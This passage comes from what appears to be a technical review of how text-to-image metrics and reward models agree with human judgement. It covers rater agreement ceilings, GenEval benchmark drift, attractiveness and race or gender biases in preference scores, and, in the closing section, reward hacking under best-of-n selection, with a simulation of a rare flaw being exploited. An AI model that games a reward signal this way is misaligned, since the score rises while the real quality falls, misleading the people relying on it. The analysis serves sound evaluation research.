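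Lin and colleagues report a higher alpha, 0.72, for ratings of images from six generators. Their raters may have been more careful, but their generators also ranged in quality from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to DALL-E 3, and such a wide spread raises alpha by itself.

Pairwise accuracy has a ceiling too, and it depends on which pairs the tester keeps. Suppose that in half of the pairs, 95% of people prefer the same image, and in the other half only 55% do. A score that always picks the more popular image agrees with 75% of individual votes. If three people judge each pair and the tester keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, the same score matches 92% of the remaining labels, because this removes most of the close calls.

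*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2025) uses pairs on which experts strongly agreed, with 1,000 for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. At its release, people were over 90% accurate on these pairs, compared with 75 to 80% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best automated judge, and 66 to 75% for GPT-5. Both Gemini 3 Pro and people would probably be less accurate on pairs that had not been filtered for agreement.

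### How well current scores agree with people

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Kasaei and colleagues, compares 12 metrics with human ratings of 2,400 images in eight categories. The table shows Spearman correlations for nine of the metrics in five of the categories, and each metric's average over all eight categories. DA Score is a metric based on questions about each object's attributes.

| Metric | Colour | Texture | 3D spatial | Complex prompts | Numbers | Average of eight |
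|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| DSG | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
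| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Kasaei and colleagues conclude that no metric dominates. Six metrics each lead at least one category, although some leads are tiny. With about 300 images per category, a correlation near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.05, so DSG's lead of 0.01 over HPS on 3D spatial relations means little. VQAScore has the best average, and its lead on complex prompts is large.

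All the metrics do poorly on 3D relations, but without knowing how repeatable the ratings are in each category, one can't tell whether the problem is in the metrics or the ratings. The images are also old, since they come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and four methods from the same period.

A second analysis in the paper is less useful. Kasaei and colleagues predicted the human ratings from all 12 metrics at once and interpreted large coefficients as strong contributions. But a coefficient depends on its metric's units, and a metric with a narrow range of values needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. PickScore has the largest coefficient for colour, 2.47, despite its correlation of only 0.26.

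For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy and colleagues studied overall judgements of quality. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on a five-level scale, from "first image significantly better" to "second image significantly better". They rated each pair overall and on six attributes, such as anatomy, style and whether the right objects were present. Agreement on the overall rating was:

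| Model | Pearson correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.498 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.407 | 0.140 |
| ImageReward | 0.398 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.362 | 0.071 |
| VQAScore | 0.356 | 0.110 |

The ranking of the scorers depends on which statistic is used. PickScore ranks first by correlation and GPT-4o by kappa, and the order of VQAScore and Gemini also reverses. Kappa is low for all of them, partly because it treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" as different answers.

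People agreed with one another far better than the models agreed with them, although Parthasarathy and colleagues write that the models align well with humans. When college students rated some of the same pairs as the researchers, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute, and kappa was between 0.34 and 0.70. These pairs are the study's only direct evidence of how closely people agree, because just one researcher rated each pair. Parthasarathy and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, but they calculate it over the ratings of each generator, so it doesn't measure whether two people agree about the same two images.

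The researchers' overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of every attribute except the presence of the right objects. Claude's overall ratings did correlate strongly with that attribute, while GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes were only weakly related to one another. Parthasarathy and colleagues infer that models with similar overall agreement process images quite differently from people.

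The procedure may explain part of the contrast. Each researcher filled in all seven ratings for a pair at once, so a momentary impression could affect all of them, as in Thorndike's halo effect. The models answered a separate prompt for each attribute, and any noise in those answers would weaken the correlations between attributes. These differences can't easily explain Claude's emphasis on objects, though.

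A separate test with known answers supports the idea that the models overlook things people notice. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half with normal joints and half with impossible ones. A human evaluator classified 78.2% of them correctly, while the best of the five general models classified 52.0% correctly, barely above chance. The models often called athletic poses, such as kicking a ball, impossible. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

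### Two validations from 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 report very different levels of agreement between their VLM judges and humans. For ACVA-Bench, three annotators graded 90 images using the same questions as the judge, Qwen3.6-27B. Wang and colleagues then compared the results on a three-level scale.

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Same level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator | 0.622 | 69.6% | 97.0% |
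| Judge with annotators | 0.362 | 46.3% | 91.1% |

The high figures in the last column are weak evidence that the judge agrees with people. Two ratings on a three-level scale are always within one level of each other unless one is at the top and the other at the bottom. Ratings drawn at random, with each level equally likely, would fall within one level 78% of the time, and a judge that always chose the middle level would score 100%. Wang and colleagues warn readers to consider exact agreement as well, and they don't claim that the judge is equivalent to a person.

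Dividing the correlation of 0.362 by the ceiling of 0.79 gives about 0.46, so the judge falls well short of the annotators even after correcting for their disagreements. With 90 images, the 95% interval around 0.362 is roughly 0.17 to 0.53.

V-Score, the metric in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, tests whether image generators take figures of speech literally. If a prompt describes an island "shaped like a fat dragon standing up", the image should show an island and no dragon. For each image, GPT-5.5 answers four multiple-choice questions worth 0 to 3 points each. They cover whether the subject is present, whether the figurative object is absent, whether the scene is coherent and whether the image conveys the intended meaning. V-Score correlated at 0.939 with the average rating of 12 participants on 30 images.

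Averaging over 12 people explains little of the difference between 0.939 and 0.362. The formulas predict that if ACVA-Bench had used 12 annotators similar to its three, the judge's correlation with their average would have been about 0.45. The small sample doesn't explain the difference either, since the 95% interval around 0.939 runs from about 0.87 to 0.97.

The tasks and the judges also differ, and the difference in tasks probably matters a great deal. In V-Score's main test, over 70% of images got full marks on three of the four questions, but 57.9% got 0 or 1 on the question about the figurative object. So much of the variation in V-Score comes from whether an unwanted dragon is visible, which people and models can easily see. It is much harder to judge whether a picture expresses loyalty, and ACVA-Bench's annotators also disagreed about such questions. The 30 images could also have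 raised the correlation if they included many clear successes and failures.

Even a correlation of 0.939 over varied images doesn't show that V-Score can rank current generators. The five it tested had average scores between 77.4 and 79.3 out of 100, so a small bias for or against one of them could change their order.

### Agreement as generators improve

A validation can also go out of date. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines GenEval, a popular benchmark from 2023 with 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. GenEval finds objects with a detector trained on COCO photographs and identifies colours with CLIP. When it was released, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images. For the new study, three people judged every image from eight generators, some of which were also tested with expanded prompts, giving 23,226 annotations.

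The table shows the share of correct images according to GenEval and to people. The last column comes from a simple calculation, not from the study.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap in points | Gap if GenEval always misjudged 17% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 8.6 |
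| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 14.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap benchmark drift. They attribute it to generated images no longer resembling those that GenEval's models can handle. For example, the detector missed the dining table in an image generated by Bagel, perhaps because COCO images usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them.

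But the gap would also grow if the detector's accuracy never changed. Suppose GenEval misjudges a fixed share e of both correct and incorrect images, and a share h of a generator's images is correct. GenEval then passes h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e of the images, and the gap is

h − [h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e] = e(2h − 1)

At h = 0.5, wrongly failed and wrongly passed images cancel out. As generators improve, few incorrect images remain for GenEval to pass by mistake, so nearly all of its errors lower the score. Setting e to 17%, GenEval's error rate at release, reproduces much of the pattern in the table.

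The ranking of the generators is better evidence of drift. A constant error rate shrinks the differences between generators but doesn't change their ranking, except by chance. People rated Gemini 5.4 points above Bagel, while GenEval scored it 3.4 points below, so GenEval apparently underrates Gemini's images relative to Bagel's.

GenEval no longer supports the comparisons people use it for. Researchers often claim progress from gains of 2 to 3 points, which are far smaller than the current gaps between GenEval scores and human judgement. The benchmark has also become too easy, since people judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators correct when the prompts were expanded.

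GenEval 2, the replacement, has 800 harder prompts, and the best generator gets every detail right on only 35.8% of them. Its metric, Soft-TIFA, combines a VLM's judgements of individual details. Kamath and colleagues report that Soft-TIFA has a 94.5% chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one (its AUROC), against 92.4% for VQAScore with the same VLM. They argue that judging details separately should make the metric less prone to drift.

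However, high agreement on one benchmark may not carry over to others. *DynEval* (2026) lists the agreement of GenEval 2's evaluator as about 0.7 on GenEval 2 itself and 0.39 to 0.60 on three other benchmarks. *DynEval* proposes a competing evaluator, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Testers who adopt an existing metric can check it on each new generator at moderate cost. If people label 300 of the generator's images and the metric differs from their labels on about 17% of them, the difference between the metric's pass rate and the human pass rate has a 95% interval of about ±5 points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like Gemini's, but not to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

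## When human preference and the target property pull apart

A metric isn't always wrong when it disagrees with people about which image is better. Suppose the prompt asks for three red apples on a blue plate, and a metric scores a plain picture of exactly that above a glossy picture with only two apples, which most people prefer. If the tester asked people which picture fits the prompt better, they were wrong. If the tester asked which picture they like better, nobody was wrong, and the tester has to decide whether the metric was meant to measure prompt match or liking. A metric meant to measure prompt match would also be wrong if it agreed with people and scored the glossy picture higher.

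Some researchers find that reward scores are too literal for human taste, while others find that the scores match human taste so closely that they don't reflect whether an image shows what the prompt asks for.

### Detailed images that score lower

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that, when a prompt is short, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward favour a bare image that shows only what the prompt mentions over a rich image that people would like better. In their view, these preference models inherit the fault from the models they were built from. PickScore and HPSv2 began as CLIP, and ImageReward began as BLIP, which also matches images to texts.

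Their explanation treats the image v and the text t as carrying amounts of information, written I. The image's information has a part that it shares with the text and a part of its own, such as texture and atmosphere:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

CLIPScore ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

Extra detail raises I(v|t), which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls. Suppose the prompt carries 4 units of information. A bare picture that shows all 4 and adds 5 of its own scores 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. A rich picture that shows all 4 and adds 12 scores 4 / √(4 × 16), or 0.50. A picture that shows only 3 of the 4 and adds 1 scores 3 / √(4 × 4), or 0.75, higher than both. If the formula were right, CLIPScore would fail as a measure of prompt match too, because it would rank a picture that omits part of the prompt above two that show all of it.

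The formula is an analogy. CLIPScore depends on the angle between two vectors, and Ba and colleagues don't derive a link between that angle and these quantities, so their argument depends on their experiments.

In one experiment, a language model wrote refined versions of 800 base prompts, adding detail and style. Six generators made images from both the base and refined prompts. The table shows how the average scores changed from the base images to the refined ones. T and L are two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

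| Generator | CLIPScore | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetics predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | −0.027 | −0.266 | −0.294 | +0.285 |
| SDXL | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.064 | +0.411 |
| SD 3.5-T | −0.014 | −0.041 | −0.022 | +0.225 |
| SD 3.5-L | −0.022 | −0.083 | −0.097 | +0.301 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | −0.014 | −0.081 | −0.082 | +0.252 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.007 | −0.015 | −0.122 | +0.204 |

Every text-based score fell for every generator, and the aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, always rose. Most of the falls in the preference models' scores were small, however. If the averages are on the scale of PickScore's training rule, a lead of 0.12 gives the base image about a 53% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.02 gives it barely more than 50%. Only SD 1.5 has a larger lead, which gives 57%.

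### Whether detail causes the drop

The refined prompts can add a gradient background or cinematic post-processing, so the images differ from the base images in style and content as well as in detail. A longer prompt also gives a generator more chances to make mistakes. If it renders the cinematic lighting but omits one of the apples, the score should fall.

Ba and colleagues reject this second explanation because they filtered out refined prompts that conflicted with the originals. Experts checked a random sample of 1,000 items from a larger dataset they built the same way and found that 95% of the images met the requirements. This suggests that a strong generator usually keeps the core of the prompt. But that dataset came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and SD 1.5 probably handles long prompts much worse. A pass or fail check would also miss a slight loss of accuracy.

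If extra detail lowers the scores, they should fall most for the generators whose images gained the most detail. The table allows a rough test of this, with the change in the aesthetics predictor's score as a crude proxy for added detail. The rank correlation between that change and the fall in score is 0.93 for CLIPScore, but only 0.37 for ImageReward and −0.09 for PickScore. Six generators are too few to settle the question, but the explanation fits CLIPScore much better than the preference models.

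To isolate the cause, a tester would have to add only detail, for example by repainting an empty background in steps without changing the apples or plate. One panel would then judge which image better matches the prompt, and another which image they like better. If the match panel saw no difference but the score fell, the score would be wrong. If the match panel also rated the busier images lower, the score would be tracking prompt match correctly, and a developer who wants images people like would need a different target.

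### A repair that learned from assumed preferences

Ba and colleagues propose two new scores. The Image-Contained-Text score, or ICT, is meant to measure how much of the prompt an image contains, without a penalty for anything extra. They base its training labels on a capped CLIPScore:

C = min(CLIPScore / θ, 1)

With a threshold θ of 0.30, for instance, a CLIPScore of 0.24 gives an ICT score of 0.8, while 0.30 and 0.36 both give 1. Extra detail therefore doesn't lower the ICT score as long as the image stays above the threshold, but neither do missing objects. The second score, HP, is computed from the image alone and is meant to measure its appeal. The combined score is ICT × HP.

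Each training example contains three images. Two come from Pick-a-Pic, where a user chose one over the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the third from a refined prompt, and Ba and colleagues assume that people would prefer it to both. In ICT's labels, this third image gets the maximum score. The rejected image also never scores higher than the chosen one, so preference affects a score that is supposed to measure only content.

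The table shows how often several scores put each pair in the expected order.

| Score | Chosen over rejected | Refined over chosen | Refined over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ICT × HP | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |

The new score beats PickScore by nearly 10 points on average across the three columns. But only the first column uses labels from people, and there PickScore leads by more than 8 points. In the other two, the refined image always comes from one modern generator, and the image it is compared with comes from the older generators used for Pick-a-Pic. A score could reach 100% on those columns just by recognising the modern generator's style.

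The same columns also weaken the original complaint, since PickScore rates the refined image higher than the chosen one about three times in four. It seems to score refined images slightly lower only when the base image comes from the same generator. There is good reason to doubt CLIPScore when it penalises a detailed image, but the evidence against the preference models is thin until people compare the base and refined images.

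### Attractive faces and the people who rank them

Human judgements can themselves miss the stated target. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this with 47 participants, each of whom ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, and revealed only at the end that half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

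Each set contained two real photographs, and the main analysis compares only these. Both are real, so neither should have much of an advantage in fidelity. On average, participants rated the photograph they had ranked higher as more attractive. This was statistically significant for both fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Participants also tended to rank faces higher if they found them more trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. They did not tend to rank familiar faces higher.

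Raters asked for an aesthetic preference may reasonably favor an attractive face, but raters asked about fidelity should ignore attractiveness, so the attractiveness effect is a bias in their ratings. It may even be an error of perception. Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people saw pairs of real faces and were more likely to judge the attractive ones real.

Participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive, a weakness Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. Collecting the attractiveness ratings from a separate group would remove the problem.

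### A simulated leaderboard

To see what such choices might do to a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate contests between real and generated faces. Image leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two competitors' ratings are R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

One contest used the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set. The photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34 and the generated faces 68, and the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. In the reverse contest, the photographs averaged 64 and the generated faces 54, but the photographs led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons.

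Each rating has a standard error of 0.6 points over the 10,000 simulations. This reflects only the random order of the matches, because every simulation reuses the same rankings. With 47 people and 20 sets, there are about 940 comparisons, and even if these were independent, the standard error of the 124-point lead would be about 12 points. That lead is still clearly real, but the 12-point lead in the reverse contest could easily be chance.

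The faces in the contests were also selected using attractiveness ratings that the same participants gave after ranking. Mannering and colleagues present the result as a possible vulnerability of leaderboards, not an estimate of how distorted existing ones are. Two competing generators are unlikely to differ by 34 points in attractiveness, and many leaderboard prompts don't ask for a face.

### How much the wording matters

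Preference datasets give raters different instructions. Pick-a-Pic tells users to click the image they personally prefer. The instructions for HPD, the data behind the HPS models, mention personal aesthetic appeal, and those for ImageReward put the least emphasis on taste. If wording changes how much raters weigh attractiveness, models trained on these datasets learn to reward different things.

Mannering and colleagues found that the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked photographs was larger under the aesthetic wording. Their p-value of 0.028 came from a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056.

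A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, but the simulated contests give a rough idea of it. The win shares below are calculated from the Elo ratings.

| Contest | Fidelity wording | Aesthetic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive generated faces against less attractive photographs: wins for generated faces | 66% | 68% |
| Attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces: wins for photographs | 50% | 53% |

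The wording changes the result by only about 2 to 4 points, which is within the noise for groups this small. Asking about fidelity may reduce the bias, but most of it clearly remains. Participants who spent longer on the survey also showed less bias, although this wasn't statistically significant.

Even so, when two images are close, a small change in the raters' priorities can change which one most of them choose. Suppose face A leads face B by 0.5 units in fidelity, B leads A by 1 unit in attractiveness, and raters give attractiveness a weight of 0.8. B is then ahead by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so under the Bradley-Terry rule 57% of raters choose B. With a weight of 0.4, A is ahead by 0.1, and 52% choose A.

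A preference model that learned perfectly from the first group would also put B ahead by 0.3, and more votes from similar people would only confirm its ranking. Pairs in which one image is deliberately damaged without changing the face's attractiveness could reveal the problem.

### Attractiveness in the scores themselves

Mannering and colleagues tested whether preference models have learned this bias. They used an editing model to change one facial attribute at a time, such as hair colour or pale skin, in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. Editing 40 attributes at four strengths produced 16,000 images. They scored each image with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the scores with edit strength.

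They also scored images that five generators had made from written descriptions of faces, using each description as the prompt for the score. A separate model estimated how attractive each face was. The second column of the table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the five generators.

| Preference model | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Correlation with estimated attractiveness of generated faces |
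|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | |

"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes for every model in the table except ImageReward, where "narrow eyes" was strongest (−0.39). "Attractive" wasn't among the top five for CLIPScore or the aesthetics predictor. Several of the preference models were fine-tuned from CLIP, so the bias probably came from the human choices they were trained on.

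When an editing model makes a face more attractive, it may also make it look younger, smooth its skin or improve the lighting, because it learned what "attractive" means from labelled portraits. For PickScore, "young" and "oval face" have correlations of 0.56 and 0.55, almost as high as "attractive". Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two datasets with attractiveness labels, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the labels in both. Editing errors can't explain that correlation, but a professional portrait of an attractive celebrity may also be a better photograph.

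The lower correlations for generated faces are more relevant to ordinary use because they come from natural variation among images instead of deliberate edits, and because the prompts describe things besides the face that can affect the score. Errors in the attractiveness estimates will have lowered these correlations somewhat. When a language model wrote a caption for each edited face, the correlation with "attractive" also tended to fall, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

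Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its instructions put less weight on personal taste and because its annotators rated each image on several criteria before ranking them. That may be right, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its underlying network, images and annotators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

They also propose a correction, which replaces each score S with

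Ŝ = S + β₀ × A + β₁

where A is the face's estimated attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ to make the new score nearly independent of A while changing S as little as possible. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.09.

This helps when comparing images from one generator but not when comparing generators, because Mannering and colleagues fit the two numbers separately for each generator. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect how strongly the scores depend on A, so β₁ takes the value that keeps the average of Ŝ equal to the average of S. A generator that makes prettier faces therefore keeps its whole advantage in average score. Fitting one correction to images from all the generators together would avoid this.

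### Prompts that ask for unattractive images

With faces, the prompts usually don't specify attractiveness. The conflict is sharper when the prompt explicitly asks for something most people dislike. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that they asked for qualities such as poor lighting, low detail or a gloomy mood. Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The test is whether a metric gives the higher score to the image that better matches the rewritten prompt.

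Qwen3-VL also supplied the reference answers. Its ratings agreed well with people's, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more) of 0.80. Guo and colleagues removed ties, which leaves out the closest cases.

| Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
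| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

HPSv3 does worse than a coin toss. The high accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the image made from the rewritten prompt is usually the right answer. How often can be worked out from another statistic in the paper, F1. If a is the accuracy, the share of all pairs in which a score correctly picks that image is

F1 × (1 − a) / (2 × (1 − F1))

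CLIP-L has an F1 of 0.954, so its share is 0.954 × 0.087 / (2 × 0.046), or about 0.90. This means the image from the rewritten prompt must be the right answer in at least about nine in ten pairs. A program that always picked that image would be about as accurate as CLIP-L and more accurate than PickScore. BLIP-L's F1 of 0.972 would put its share at only 0.61, so one of its numbers may be misprinted or come from a different set of pairs.

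AUROC is a better guide because always giving the same answer would score only 0.5. By this measure, CLIP-L and BLIP-L still come first, and HPSv3 is still below chance. Mistakes in the reference answers can't easily explain HPSv3's result, since random mistakes would pull its accuracy towards 0.5, not below it.

PickScore and ImageReward choose correctly most of the time, although both do worse than CLIP-L. Only HPSv2.1, which is close to chance, and HPSv3 clearly fail. The study therefore doesn't show that preference models in general reject unattractive images.

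### Angry faces and blurred photographs

Two further tests support the finding about HPSv3. In one, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to change the emotion to anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the right picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%.

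The negative versions all went through an extra round of editing, so a score that is sensitive to editing flaws could rate the happy originals higher for that reason. But HPSv2 was right 64% to 88% of the time on the same pictures. Editing flaws could explain the difference only if HPSv3 were much more sensitive to them than HPSv2.

The other test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur or film grain. For each photograph, a generator made a clean counterpart from a description that left the effect out. HPSv3 scored the clean images an average of 5.9 points higher than the photographs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt used for scoring included the effect. The clean images may also differ from the photographs in content, but small differences can't easily explain a gap that large.

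Guo and colleagues also point out that about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, below most modern generators on HPSv3's leaderboard. This comparison is much weaker because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry rule doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

### Is the model doing its job?

A defender of HPSv3 can reply that it models average preference, and most people do prefer clear, cheerful pictures. Guo and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the models do what their developers claimed and that the problem is the task itself. They argue that a user who asks for a bleak, grainy picture has a legitimate artistic purpose, and that a system that returns a polished one pushes that user towards the majority's taste. They add that users wouldn't have to give anything up, because some commercial generators already handle prompts for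 both conventional and deliberately unattractive images well.

They also consider the objection that such images are simply flawed. Of the qualities they tested, they think only low clarity might count as a technical flaw, and photographers often use blur on purpose.

The reply works if the target is how much the average person would like an image without a prompt. But HPSv3 takes the prompt as an input, and people use it to grade generators that are supposed to follow prompts. For that purpose, scoring a happy face above an angry one is wrong when the prompt asks for an angry face, however many people like happy faces.

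If the target is instead the preference of the person who wrote the prompt, the choice of raters is the problem. HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who agreed at least 80% with professional artists, and trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. Guo and colleagues point out that this removes the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. Pick-a-Pic recorded the choices of users who had typed the prompts themselves and knew what they wanted, which might help explain PickScore's better results. It can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward was trained on hired annotators' judgments and has almost the same AUROC as PickScore.

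These results seem to contradict the claim by Ba and colleagues that preference models are too literal. Both could be true if a preference score combines prompt match and looks. Refined prompts improve an image's looks and may slightly reduce its match, so the score barely changes. When someone asks for an ugly image, an ugly result gains in match but loses heavily in looks, and its score depends on how much weight the model gives to each. A preference score is therefore a poor way to judge images when the two conflict. An alignment metric and a separate score for looks would at least show the user which one is lost.

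### Race, gender and occupation

Scores sometimes favor a characteristic that nobody has stated a preference for. Abdel Magid and colleagues audited PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIPScore for demographic bias, using sets of images that show similar people who differ mainly in apparent race or gender. The images came from three datasets, one of plain faces and two of people in occupational and other settings. The prompts described people, for example as warm or dishonest, or named an occupation.

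For each model, dataset and prompt, they fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × race × gender + error

after rescaling the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A β₂ of 0.3 would mean that images of women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than matching images of men.

For a typical reward model, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation, as did about 23 of the 30 with the largest combined effects of race and gender. The gender gaps tended to follow US employment figures, with higher scores for images of whichever gender is more common in the job. They were smaller when the image included a uniform or a workplace.

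HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked images of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

The images in a set aren't perfectly matched. They may also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and a generator may draw some groups better than others. HPS and ImageReward consistently score White faces higher, which could partly reflect such differences in image quality. But image quality can't explain why VQAScore's ranking reverses when the same images are scored against a different prompt, or why the gender gap depends on the occupation.

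Whether the occupational gaps are errors depends on what the score is meant to measure. A plain portrait doesn't show whether its subject is a nurse, so a model can guess the person's job more accurately by using employment statistics. That would also explain why the gaps shrink when a uniform is visible. But the user of an alignment metric wants to know whether the picture fulfils the prompt, and a man in a nurse's uniform fulfils "a photo of a nurse" as well as a woman does. Employment statistics also can't justify the whole pattern, because the models scored men higher even for a substantial number of occupations in which most workers are women. Abdel Magid and colleagues found no occupations in which most workers are men but the models scored women higher.

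The biases have larger effects when someone uses the scores to alter images. Abdel Magid and colleagues raised images' scores by adjusting the random noise used to generate them, with prompts that didn't mention race. On average, 89.2% of the images that initially showed non-White people were classified as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIPScore. When they lowered the scores instead, non-White people were more likely to keep their apparent race, so the drift depends on whether the score is raised or lowered. The classification relied on CLIP, so the CLIPScore figure is the least independent. In another experiment, with prompts that specified gender, optimising with PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

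A tester can separate occupational bias from differences in image quality by scoring the same images against a neutral prompt as well:

occupation effect = (woman − man, for "a photo of a nurse") − (woman − man, for "a photo of a person")

Suppose the woman's image leads by 0.5 on the nurse prompt and trails by 0.2 on the neutral one. The occupation effect is then 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. Any advantage one image has on both prompts cancels out, as does any constant the model adds for a particular prompt. If both images clearly show a nurse at work, the target property doesn't explain the remaining 0.7, so the score is wrong to include it.

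## What happens when the score is optimised

A score can track how well images match their prompts and agree with human judgements on a random sample, yet still mislead anyone who selects or trains for high scores. An image can score highly because it is good, because its score has a large positive error, or both. Errors that roughly cancel in a random sample don't cancel among the top-scoring images, because a mediocre image with a positive error can outrank a good one with a negative error. Reward hacking is the extreme case, in which optimisation raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

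### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n images for one prompt. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality and puts 75% of random pairs of images in the right order.

Suppose the score also has a rare flaw. One image in 100 has garish colours, which give it a score of 10 although its quality is −2. This lowers accuracy on random pairs only from 75% to about 74%, so ordinary validation would probably miss the flaw. The table shows the average score and quality of the chosen image, without and with the flaw.

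| n | Score | Quality | Score, with flaw | Quality, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.79 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.61 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 6.49 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 9.54 | −1.69 |

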